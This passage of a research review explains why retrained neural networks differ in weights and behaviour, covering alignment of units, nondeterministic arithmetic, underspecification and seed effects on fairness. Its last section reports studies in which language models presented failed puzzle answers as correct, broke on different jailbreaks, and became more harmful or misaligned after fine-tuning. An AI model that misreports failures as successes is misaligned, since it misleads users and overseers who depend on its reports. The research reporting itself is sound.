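| Weight matching, with rotation of the residual stream | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, with reordering of the residual stream | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotation of the residual stream | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching starts from the result of weight matching and adjusts it by gradient steps to lower the loss of the mixed network. It removed the barrier between the image classifiers completely when rotations were allowed in the residual stream, but a barrier remained when only reorderings were allowed there. The remaining barrier counts against the conjecture in its original form for transformers but doesn't refute it, since a better search might find a better order.

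For the language models, even the best alignment left a barrier. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, an increase of 0.41 means that the mixed network gives the right next token about two-thirds of the probability that the original networks give it. Without alignment, that share drops to roughly 1%. Alignment therefore helps a lot, but it does not make the two networks interchangeable weight by weight. The models were also tiny by current standards.

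Most of the correspondence between the two networks seems to have been in the weights before learned matching. Theus and colleagues found that learned matching left the order of heads and MLP units essentially unchanged and made only small corrections to the rotation. Every step also preserves the second network's function, and they measured the barrier on separate test data. Without this evidence, we might suspect that learned matching forces a connection between unrelated networks, because it optimises almost the same quantity that the barrier measures and a rotation of a 256-number residual stream has 32,640 adjustable angles.

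They also aligned image classifiers of different widths. The loss rose for mixtures near the smaller network, but they found mixtures closer to the larger one that worked without a loss barrier.

### Exact copies and similar networks

In *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026) ran two experiments that distinguish exact copies from networks that are only similar. They first shuffled the units of single networks, including ResNet18 and another image classifier, VGG11, and tried to undo the shuffle. Weight matching returned every unit to its original position, and the distance between the original and restored weights fell to zero.

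They then tried to align networks that had been trained separately. These were neural radiance fields, or NeRFs, which store a three-dimensional scene in their weights and can draw it from any angle. Horioka and colleagues averaged the weights of two NeRFs of the same scene and measured the typical error of a pixel in the resulting pictures:

- 0.49 without alignment;
- 0.29 with weight matching;
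- 0.20 with their own method, which fixes the pairs more gradually;
- 0.16 with activation matching, which needs data as well as weights.

On this scale, black is 0 and white is 1, so even the best average was visibly worse than a faithful picture. The result comes from eight scenes and one pair of seeds, so the exact numbers could change. But it shows that a method that undoes every shuffle perfectly can fail on retrained networks, presumably because no shuffle makes them match exactly.

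Retrained networks can also compute different functions that agree on the training data. Suppose that two inputs are always equal in the training data. Then relu(x₁), relu(x₂) and relu(0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂) give the same output on every example, so all three fit the data equally well. On the new input x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, they give 1, 0 and 0. Inputs in real data are rarely exactly equal, but Bürgin and colleagues argue that real data often vary in far fewer directions than each example has numbers, as when neighbouring pixels have similar brightness. Many different weights then give almost the same outputs on the data but can give very different outputs elsewhere.

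Bürgin and colleagues also examined designs that make alignment unnecessary. Developers can fix some weights at the same random values in every training run, which makes some roles easier for one unit to fill than for another. If the fixed weights are large enough and the data vary in enough directions, each unit tends to end up in the same role in every run, and the networks can be averaged without alignment. However, these networks learn some features less well. Someone who wants comparable weight files from every run could ask for such a design, but it would not help with existing models.

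*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) aligns collections of existing networks to a shared order, so no single network has to serve as the reference.

Two networks can have a low loss barrier between them and still compute different functions. For example, two classifiers might each get five of 100 images wrong, with no errors in common. Their losses could be equal, and the loss could stay flat along the line between their weights, yet they would disagree on ten images. Measuring how often retrained networks disagree requires comparing their outputs.

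### Distance between weight files

The simplest way to compare two weight files is to subtract them number by number, square the differences, add the squares and take the square root. The table applies this to the absolute-value network, whose weights are (w₁, w₂, v₁, v₂) = (1, −1, 1, 1).

| Change | New weights | Function | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the units | (−1, 1, 1, 1) | absolute value | 2.83 |
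| Rescale the positive unit by 1,000 | (1000, −1, 0.001, 1) | absolute value | 999 |
| Set one output weight to zero | (1, −1, 1, 0) | relu(x) | 1 |

The network closest to the original is the only one that computes a different function. An inspector who accepted every file within a distance of 1 would pass that network, which is wrong for every negative input, and reject two that compute the original function exactly.

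A small enough change to the weights has only a small effect on the output for a given input, but how small it must be depends on how the network is scaled. If we add 0.01 to the positive unit's output weight, the unit's output rises by 1%. If we first rescale the unit to 0.01·relu(100x), the same addition doubles its output. Rescaling also affects curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises around the final weights. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds* notes that rescaling can increase curvature without limit while the function stays the same.

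We can remove some of these effects before measuring the distance between two networks. Rescaling doesn't change the product of the weights along a path from input to output, since 1 × 1 equals 2 × 0.5. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) argues for comparing networks through a representation that ignores both rescaling and order. This helps detect a stolen model that someone has disguised by shuffling and rescaling its units. If the distance is then zero, the two networks compute the same function. If it isn't, they may still compute the same function through a hidden symmetry, differ harmlessly, or differ in a way that matters, and an inspector can't tell which from the distance.

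## Why retraining ends at different weights

Two runs of the same training procedure reach different weights because each involves many random choices and because computers don't always round sums the same way. Training then magnifies even the smallest of these differences. Symmetries allow many weight settings to compute the same function, but they don't explain why the runs reach different settings.

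### Choices that depend on the seed

Training has to start from unequal weights. If both units of the absolute-value network started with an input weight of 0.5 and an output weight of 1, they would respond identically to every example and receive the same gradient. They would therefore stay identical, and the network would return 0 for every negative input. Random initial weights prevent this, but each unit's role then depends on those random values.

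The order of the data affects the final weights because each training step starts where the last one ended. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and its output is w. The right answer is 1 for one training example and 0 for another. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.25, each step moves w halfway towards the current example's answer. If w starts at 0, it ends at 0.25 when the example with answer 1 comes first, and at 0.5 when that example comes last.

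Many procedures also add randomness on purpose. Dropout sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero during training, and data augmentation randomly alters the examples, for instance by mirroring a photograph. According to *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020), both techniques help networks perform well on new data but also make otherwise identical runs differ.

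In reinforcement learning, random choices affect the training data. A language model writes answers by drawing each token at random according to its probabilities, and the rewards for these answers determine how the weights change. Suppose the model picks "yes" whenever a random number is below the probability of "yes". If that probability is 0.5000001 in one run and 0.4999999 in another, and the random number is 0.5 both times, the two runs choose different words. The rest of the answer and the reward may then differ too.

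*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how one program often generates the answers while another recalculates their probabilities for training, and the two do their arithmetic slightly differently. As a result, the model is in effect learning from text from a slightly different model.

All these random choices come from pseudo-random number generators, so fixing the seed repeats them on the same machine but does not control how the machine rounds.

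### Rounding and the order of addition

The common 32-bit number format keeps 24 significant binary digits. That is enough for every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but larger numbers have gaps between them. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so a computer that adds 1 to 100,000,000 has to round the result back to 100,000,000. This gives

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

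(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Both lines combine the same three numbers, and only the order differs.

Training consists largely of long sums of weighted inputs and of gradients. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among thousands of parallel threads and then combines their partial results. Pham and colleagues explain that threads adding to the same place in memory must take turns, in no guaranteed order. Some software also times several methods for an operation at the start of a run and keeps the fastest, so a brief delay can change the method and therefore the order of addition. Using four GPUs instead of two also changes the order, because the numbers are grouped into different partial sums.

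To measure these effects, Pham and colleagues trained an image classifier 16 times with identical seeds, software and hardware. The networks' accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. Rounding may not explain all of this, because software that prepares data in parallel can change the order of the examples even when the seed is fixed. The same researchers also surveyed 901 people with experience in deep learning, and 83.8% did not know about this kind of variation or were unsure whether it existed.

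### How training amplifies a tiny difference

A rounding difference in one operation is usually far smaller than in the example above. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found a difference of 0.003% in one operation's output. Such differences can grow because each training step builds on the last, and because a ReLU unit behaves very differently on either side of zero.

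Suppose a unit computes relu(wx), where w is 0.000001 in one run and −0.000001 in another. Both runs next train on x = 2, with target 2. In the first run, the unit is barely active, and a step with a learning rate of 0.05 raises w to about 0.4. In the second, the unit is inactive, so the gradient is zero and w doesn't change. One step has increased the difference between the weights from 0.000002 to about 0.4. If the next example is x = −2, also with target 2, w stays at about 0.4 in the first run and falls to about −0.4 in the second. The unit is now learning to handle positive inputs in the first run and negative inputs in the second.

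Summers and Dinneen observed this kind of growth in a real network. They trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 twice, and the only difference was one initial weight, which they changed by the smallest amount that the 32-bit format allows. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. The accuracies of the two networks then developed as follows:

| Passes through the training data | Original | One weight changed | Difference in percentage points |
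|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.56% | 25.74% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 31.12% | 33.45% | 2.33 |
| 3 | 30.85% | 41.27% | 10.42 |
| 500 (end of training) | 90.0% | 90.12% | about 0.1 |

The gap in accuracy nearly closed by the end, but the networks did not return to the same weights.

This growth depends on the network having a hidden layer. When Summers and Dinneen made equally small changes to linear classifiers, which have no hidden layer, the classifiers followed almost the same path throughout training and gave identical answers on the test data. A linear classifier's loss is shaped like a bowl, so training moves towards the bottom from any starting point. Adding a single hidden layer made training unstable.

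### Why the early steps matter most

In 2020, Frankle and colleagues tested when training is most sensitive by copying a partly trained network and training each copy with a different data order, as *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) recounts. Copies made very early ended up with a loss barrier between them, but copies made later did not.

Kwok and colleagues isolated the effect of a single disturbance by removing all other randomness from training. They copied a ResNet at various points in its training, changed the weights of one copy, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier between the trained copies. After only 0.5% of training, equally small changes had much less effect. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, produced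 a barrier.

Reordering the units with weight matching did not lower these barriers. This suggests that the copies had learned different functions and were not just shuffled versions of the same network, although a better alignment method might still find a match. Wider, shallower networks were more stable, as were networks whose learning rate rose more slowly at the start, but combining these changes did not remove the initial sensitivity.

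The term "butterfly effect" comes from the study of chaotic systems such as the weather, where small differences can grow exponentially. Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially, and they left open what determines the actual growth rate.

An earlier result by Summers and Dinneen seems to contradict the idea that the early steps are important. They trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and only then let the random choices differ. The final accuracies varied almost as much as when the choices differed from the start.

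However, the two experiments made different changes and measured different things. Summers and Dinneen's networks went through new random choices at every remaining step, while Kwok and colleagues made only one change. Networks can also vary in accuracy without a barrier between them, because they can still give different answers. The smallest disturbances matter most at the start of training, but runs that begin identically can still end at different weights.

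Fine-tuning, which continues training an existing network on a new task, starts after this sensitive phase and is usually far more stable. But Kwok and colleagues found that for some tasks, fine-tuning was less stable the longer a language model had originally been trained.

### Why the sources don't add up

If each source of randomness made its own separate contribution, removing one should noticeably reduce the variation. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested this with language models of 300 million weights. Their set-up repeated its arithmetic exactly, so only the initial weights and the data order could vary. They measured the spread of the final loss by its standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average:

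- 0.0082 when both varied;
- 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied;
- 0.0072 when only the data order varied.

Either source alone therefore produced nearly all the spread. For independent contributions that simply add up, the squares of the standard deviations should add, which would give

√(0.0076² + 0.0072²) ≈ 0.0105

for both together. However, Kim and colleagues trained only five models for each figure, and an estimate from five runs can easily be off by a third.

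Summers and Dinneen's experiment is stronger evidence, because they trained 100 image classifiers for each source. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) made a similar comparison for image generators. They scored the generators by FID, which compares the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID is better. The table gives the standard deviation in each study.

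| What varied between runs | Accuracy of image classifiers, in percentage points | FID of image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Data order | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | not measured |
| Random noise added during training | not measured | 0.34 |
| Parallel arithmetic only | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| All sources in the study | 0.26 | 0.44 |

If the four separate sources of variation in the classifiers added up, their combined standard deviation would be about 0.47, but it was 0.26. Changing one weight by the smallest possible amount gave 0.21. Any disturbance, once amplified, probably produces what is effectively a new draw from the same range of outcomes, so a second disturbance changes the draw again but does not widen the range.

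If this explanation is right, no set of initial weights should work well with every data order. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment that combined the initial weights and data orders of ten seeds. A seed's original score barely predicted how its initial weights would perform with other data orders, or how its data order would perform with other initial weights. The experiment ran each combination once, so its results are only suggestive.

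The image generators fit the explanation less well, because their sources of randomness had clearly different effects. Rounding differences from parallel arithmetic alone changed the weights by about 5–6% of their overall size, and by 33% in one run, but hardly affected FID, a measure of image quality. FID describes a whole collection of images, so it might miss differences between individual ones.

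Other measurements on language models also show that one source of randomness is enough to make training runs differ. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the loss during training differed between runs by 0.011 on average when only the initial weights varied, and by 0.016 when only the data order did. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that the benchmark scores of models with 1.3 billion weights varied substantially even when the models saw the data in the same order.

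Final loss varies little between seeds. In Kim and colleagues' standard training procedure, using ten times as many weights lowered the loss by less than 0.1, which is still about 12 times the standard deviation between seeds. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports an even smaller standard deviation, 0.0027, across five seeds of a model with 50 million weights. However, the benchmark results suggest that models with similar loss can still behave differently.

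### Making a run repeatable

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two goals. A deterministic computation gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. A bitwise reproducible computation also gives exactly the same result on different hardware.

To make training deterministic, engineers fix the seeds, keep the hardware and software unchanged, and allow only methods that add numbers in a fixed order. Two complete runs should then produce weight files with the same hash. Training is slower this way, because a processor has to wait its turn to add a number even if its result is ready. In 2021, Summers and Dinneen put the slowdown at about 15% for one widely used library.

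How much determinism slows computation now depends heavily on the operation. *DASH* (2026) reports that determinism can reduce speed by up to 37.9% when the program FlashAttention-3 calculates gradients for attention, a step in training transformers. *FoldAttention* (2026) puts the maximum loss at 25% for the newer FlashAttention-4. *DASH* also recovers part of the lost speed by scheduling the work so that processors wait less.

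These losses affect only part of a training step. Rhyner and colleagues cite a 2% overhead for deterministic training with Megatron Core, a library for training large models. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a very large model, as deterministic from end to end.

Reproducing a run on different hardware is harder, because a fixed seed and a fixed order of addition are not enough. Donaghy and colleagues list several other causes of disagreement:

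- Different types of processor can generate different random numbers from the same seed.
- Some calculate a × b + c with one rounding, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition.
- Some replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while others keep them.

Donaghy and colleagues wrote software that imposes one convention in each case and calculates every random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. They also defined a data order that does not depend on the number of machines. They used this system to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, so that outsiders can repeat any training step on ordinary hardware. According to Rhyner and colleagues, such training takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as usual.

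Rhyner and colleagues instead avoid rounding inside the sums. If we replace 100,000,000 with 1,000 in the earlier example, both calculations give 1, because no intermediate result needs rounding. The same holds for any sum in which all the numbers are whole multiples of one unit and their sizes, ignoring minus signs, add up to less than 2²⁴ units. Every partial sum then fits into the 24 binary digits of the 32-bit format, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result.

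Training with very coarse 4-bit numbers makes this condition easy to meet. In one test, 24 digits were enough for 99.2% of matrix multiplication results. Rhyner and colleagues' method, CertiSum, keeps the ordinary fast result when a quick check proves it is exact, and otherwise uses a slower exact calculation. In a test of only 200 training steps, a model with about eight billion weights went through identical states on AMD and NVIDIA processors. In the larger configurations tested, CertiSum made each step 11.8% to 60.5% slower than ordinary 4-bit training.

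### Learning the same thing from fresh data

All these methods repeat a run on the same data. In 2022, Impagliazzo, Lei, Pitassi and Sorrell proposed a stronger requirement, now known as replicability. Two people collect separate data sets, S and S′, from the same source and share only the algorithm A and its random numbers r. The algorithm is replicable if both people are very likely to get exactly the same result:

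Pr[A(S, r) = A(S′, r)] ≥ 1 − ρ

where ρ is the small probability of failure that they are willing to accept.

Estimating an average shows how an algorithm can achieve this. Two samples might give 0.549 and 0.551, which round to 0.5 and 0.6 at the nearest tenth. The algorithm therefore uses the shared random numbers to shift the rounding grid by a random amount. Both people use the same shifted grid, with values still 0.1 apart. The chance that a rounding boundary falls between estimates 0.002 apart is then 0.002/0.1, or 2%, wherever the estimates lie. Halving this chance without a coarser grid requires estimates twice as close, which takes about four times as much data.

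Impagliazzo and colleagues designed replicable algorithms for several statistics and a simple kind of classifier. The rounding trick works because two estimates of the same average get closer as the samples grow. It would not work on the weights of two ordinary neural networks, because a weight that is 0.4 in one run may be −0.4 in the other, and a fine grid would round these to different values.

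Replicability also says nothing about quality. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns zero is perfectly replicable.

### An exact repeat reproduces one draw

Repeating a training run exactly helps engineers find programming errors and can help an auditor check that published weights came from the declared code and data. But it can't show that the run was typical or that its result is good.

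Dufour and colleagues trained 25 image generators that differed only in their seeds. Their average FIDs ranged from 33.75 to 35.42, with an overall average of 34.74. A developer could train all 25 and publish only the best one, together with its seed. Anyone who repeated that run exactly would get the same network and score, but they would have to try other seeds to find out that the score overstates how well the method usually works.

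Which seed is best depends on the test. When Dufour and colleagues tuned one setting of the image-generation process for each network, eight of the 25 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. All 25 runs had followed the same training procedure correctly, so the procedure gives no reason to treat any one of them as the right result.

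## How far the behaviour of retrained networks differs

Two training runs that end at different weights may still produce networks that behave alike. How much the networks' behaviour differs depends on the measure and the data used to compare them.

### Four measures of difference

The most common measure is average accuracy, the share of test cases that a network gets right. Equally accurate networks can make different mistakes, so it is also useful to measure disagreement, the share of inputs on which two networks give different answers.

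Take two yes-or-no classifiers that are each wrong on 10 of 100 cases. If both are wrong on the same ten, they never disagree, because there is only one wrong answer to each question. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on 20 cases. In general,

disagreement = error rate of A + error rate of B − 2 × share of cases on which both are wrong

so these two classifiers may disagree on anything from 0 to 20% of cases.

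Disagreement counts only the final answers. The KL divergence, which Bushnaq and colleagues used to test their decomposition, compares the probabilities behind them:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) · log(p(s) / q(s))

Here p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the two networks give to answer s, and the sum covers all possible answers. In the first section's examples, the divergence is 0.23 when both networks prefer the same answer, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, but only 0.0008 when they narrowly prefer different answers.

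Finally, a network may work better for some groups of people than for others. Suppose two speech recognisers each get 8% of words wrong overall, and two groups of speakers contribute equally to the test. One recogniser has error rates of 12% and 4% for the two groups, and the other has 9% and 7%. The gap between the groups divided by the overall error rate is 1 for the first recogniser and 0.25 for the second.

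### Underspecification

Suppose every training input is a positive number and the right answer is the number itself. The functions x and |x| both fit this data perfectly, but for an input of −3, x gives −3 and |x| gives 3. Tests on more positive numbers can't show which function a network has learned.

The two-unit network from the first section computes |x| if the negative unit's output weight is 1, and x if it is −1. Training on positive numbers leaves the negative unit's weights at their random starting values, so the seed alone determines what the network returns for −3.

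This is an example of underspecification, where models satisfy the data and training objective equally well but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. Other researchers call a set of nearly equally good models a Rashomon set, and call it predictive multiplicity when those models give conflicting predictions.

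Underspecification differs from a flaw in the data that affects every run. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink predicted cancer in the training images, so a retrained network would probably rely on it too. Comparing retrained networks can therefore reveal underspecification, but not a defect they all share.

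To see how much underspecification matters, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNets on a large collection of photographs, changing only the seed. On ordinary test photographs, the networks were 75.9% accurate on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of them, average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

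Pairs of these networks disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs. For the kinds of object included in ObjectNet, they disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs and 51% of ObjectNet images, which show everyday objects in more varied settings and positions. The increase is partly because the networks recognised only 26% of the ObjectNet images correctly, and networks that are often wrong can disagree more often.

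Underspecification can also affect bias. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from five seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They then tested whether each model rated a sentence about, say, a doctor as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The models relied on gender to very different degrees, and the correlation between their gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

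### When the variation is harmless

The opposing view is that most of the variation between runs comes from the test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. The networks were 94.42% accurate on average, and the best and worst were 1.4 percentage points apart.

Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves to find out whether some seeds were really better. The networks that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half. Anyone who picked the highest-scoring network would mostly have picked one that was lucky with those images.

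A simple model explains the spread. Each test image works like a biased coin, which some share of networks gets wrong. If errors on different images are independent, then

variance of test accuracy = (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

where n is the number of test images and εᵢ is the share of networks that get image i wrong. This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. From the small excess, he estimated that the networks' accuracies on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points. The spread of roughly 0.2 points that Summers and Dinneen found on the same test set was therefore probably mostly luck too.

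Networks with equal accuracy can still give different answers. Only 36% of Jordan's networks classified one particular test image correctly, so the seed determined whether a network got it right. Jordan also cites research showing that two retrained networks disagree about as often as each of them is wrong.

A property called class-wise calibration explains why. Consider pictures that 30% of retrained networks call cats and 70% call dogs. If the networks are calibrated in this sense, about 30% of these pictures really show cats. A randomly chosen network is then wrong with probability

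0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

where the first product covers cats that the network calls dogs, and the second covers dogs that it calls cats. The probability that two randomly chosen networks disagree is also 0.42, because either the first calls the picture a cat and the second a dog, or the reverse. By this rule, the two classifiers with 10% errors should disagree on about 10% of cases. The rule is only approximate. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNets were wrong on 24% of ordinary photographs but disagreed on 16%.

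Jordan's conclusion also depends on the test data resembling the training data and on training being stable. He estimated that the real variation among 1,000 ResNets trained on photographs had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on similar photographs but 0.257 points on sketches. Fine-tuning a large version of BERT was unstable even on data like its training data, with a standard deviation of 2.08 points, ten times that of a smaller version.

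The two positions are therefore compatible. With stable training, the seed hardly affects average accuracy on data like the training data, as Jordan argues. It can affect accuracy a great deal on unfamiliar data, as D'Amour and colleagues argue, and it changes individual answers on both kinds of data.

### Six seeds of a speech recogniser

The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar data was sharp in one speech recogniser. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned the recogniser, Granite-Speech-2B, on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. They used six seeds and started every run from the same released weights, so the seed affected only the data order and dropout.

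The main measure was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. On new audiobook recordings, the six networks' error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the network with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest. A larger version of the model showed the same pattern across three seeds, with spreads of 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

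The seed also affected how fairly the networks treated different groups. Ginjala and colleagues compared its effect with that of a design choice, how much the model compresses audio before transcribing it. They used nine networks, one for each combination of three seeds and three degrees of compression, and compared the average gap between groups for each seed with the average for each degree of compression. If the averages differ widely between seeds but hardly at all between degrees of compression, most of the variation comes from the seed.

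| Gap in word error rate between | Variation due to seed | Variation due to compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic groups | 85.3% | 8.3% |
| Genders | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Age groups | 4.9% | 90.8% |

Each gap in the table is the difference in error rate between the worst-served and best-served groups, divided by the overall error rate. Ginjala and colleagues chose the ethnic gap as their main measure before seeing any results, so they did not pick it for being the most striking row. They tested only nine networks, but when they shuffled the seed labels 10,000 times, a seed effect this strong appeared in about 0.9% of the shuffles.

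A seed that makes a network worse for everyone could also widen the gaps. To account for this, the researchers removed the variation that overall accuracy could explain. This left 81% of the variation between seeds in the ethnic gap, but only 4% in one measure of the gap between accents, so the variation in that measure mostly reflected overall accuracy.

Black speakers had the highest error rate at every degree of compression. Their rate differed by up to 4.68 points between training runs with different seeds, while the usual 95% interval for a single network was 1.76 points wide. The interval is narrower because it accounts for random variation in which recordings are in the test, but not in training.

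With 960 hours of training recordings, the effect was much weaker. Ginjala and colleagues compared the spread produced by the seed with that produced by compression on 30 combinations of speaker group and measure. The seed produced the larger spread on 23 of them with 460 hours of recordings, but on only six with 960 hours. The additional recordings were also more varied, so it is unclear whether the amount or the variety of data made the difference. The amount alone is unlikely to explain it, because the spread in the ethnic gap had grown when the training data increased from 100 to 460 hours of similar recordings.

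### Four phases in language models

The output of a language model is a list of probabilities for the next token, so KL divergence captures more of its behaviour than accuracy does. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured this divergence between models of the same size throughout training. They used five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and found four phases:

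1. Until about step 16, all the models give every token nearly the same probability.
2. From step 16 to step 256, the models learn how common each token is, whatever the context, and quickly become more alike.
3. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they start to use the context, and models with different seeds quickly move apart.
4. After that, they slowly become more alike again, and larger models do so faster.

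The models' predictions improved through all four phases, so models can get better while becoming less alike. For example, suppose two models start by giving equal probability to every possible next word. If one then learns what usually follows "The princess lost" and the other learns what usually follows "The train left", both improve, but they now give different probabilities after both phrases.

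The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started. Larger models ended closer together, which suggests that today's much larger models may end closer still. The largest models tested had 410 million weights, however, so the experiment can't establish this.

The average also hides differences between words. By the end of training, the models agreed fairly well on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but on rare words they were further apart than before training began. The exact size of these differences is uncertain because Fehlauer and colleagues used only 4,662 tokens, all from English text. Still, a test that averages over ordinary text would mostly measure the words on which retrained models agree.

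### A model that kept its language but not its accuracy

The speech recogniser's accuracy on familiar data was stable, but its other behaviour varied. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found almost the reverse in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with about 35 billion weights to write its reasoning in Greek, and repeated one training run with three seeds.

| Seed | Average accuracy | Score on logic questions | Answers without the required final line | Greek letters in a typical reasoning text |
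|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% | 100% |

Before fine-tuning, the model wrote none of 1,000 reasoning texts mainly in Greek. All three fine-tuning runs changed this completely, but the resulting models' accuracy differed by up to 7.7 percentage points. This difference was larger than any effect of data or training method that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured, so they withdrew five conclusions.

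The second network left out the required answer line far more often than the others, so part of its low score may come from how it presented its answers rather than from worse reasoning. The logic questions asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. In one of the researchers' models, a change of seed cut the share of true statements that it labelled correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%, with the model shifting towards answering "unknown".

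Three runs also give little evidence of how often such a failure happens. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the standard deviation of accuracy at 4.4 points, but its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. They also point out that the share of Greek letters looks especially stable because it can't rise above 100%. The typical length of the reasoning is better evidence of stability because it has no such limit, and it stayed between 132 and 152 words.

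This result shows that retraining can reproduce more than accuracy. How consistently a behaviour recurs may depend on how strongly training constrains it. Every reasoning example in this training run was in Greek, so a model that reasoned in another language would have fitted the data badly whatever its seed.

### Admitting failure and other safety-relevant behaviour

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation directly in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*. They examined whether language models admit that they have failed to solve a puzzle, which is to combine four numbers into a given target. For instance, a model can make 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 6 as 6 × 4 × (3 − 2).

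The researchers first used examples to teach small models to report their failures, then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions but not honest reports. For a larger model with 32 billion weights, they skipped the examples and asked for reports in the prompt. The table shows the range of results across training runs.

| Model | Runs | Puzzles solved | Failures admitted |
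|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 34.0–49.0% | 25.7–90.3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 37.5–49.2% | 7.2–90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8 | 30.2–61.9% | 5.6–62.8% |

The 20 small Qwen models solved fairly similar shares of the puzzles, but one reported about nine in ten of its failures and another only about one in four. When a model did not report a failure, it either stopped without comment or presented a wrong answer as correct. Across 19 runs of a model with seven billion weights, the share of failures presented as successes ranged from 2% to 59%.

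The larger models are weaker evidence for a special problem with honesty, because their ability to solve the puzzles also varied more. The figures for the 32-billion-weight model depend on how strictly one defines an admission. People who read the answers without knowing which run produced them put the range at 17% to 100%. Smaller experiments with models from the Gemma and Phi families did not show such a large spread.

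To test whether the instability was specific to honesty, Feng and colleagues trained models to use the harmless phrase "Thanks for the question." If nothing in the prompt indicated when to use it, its frequency after retraining ranged from 0 to 90%. The researchers then added one of two markers to every prompt and trained the models to use the phrase only after the first marker. All 20 runs followed this rule perfectly halfway through training, and 19 still did at the end. The phrase was the same in both experiments, so the difference in results is good evidence that the instability comes from how weakly training specifies a behaviour.

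Developers can reduce the variation by penalising a model for moving away from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. The penalty lowered the standard deviation of the admission rate from 18.9 to 8.9 percentage points in the small Qwen model, and from 28 to 9 points in the model with seven billion weights. The small model became somewhat worse at the puzzles, while the larger one improved slightly.

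Other safety-relevant behaviour differs between runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that the prompts that get past a model's safety training depend more on its particular pretraining run than on its pretraining data. In one experiment in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same fine-tuning produced a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Fine-tuning still made the model more harmful in every case, so only the size of the effect varied.

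Some apparent differences between seeds may be measurement noise. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model on insecure code with three seeds. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to 4.25%, 1.75% and 2.75% of test questions, but the uncertainty intervals overlap, so the true rates may be the same.

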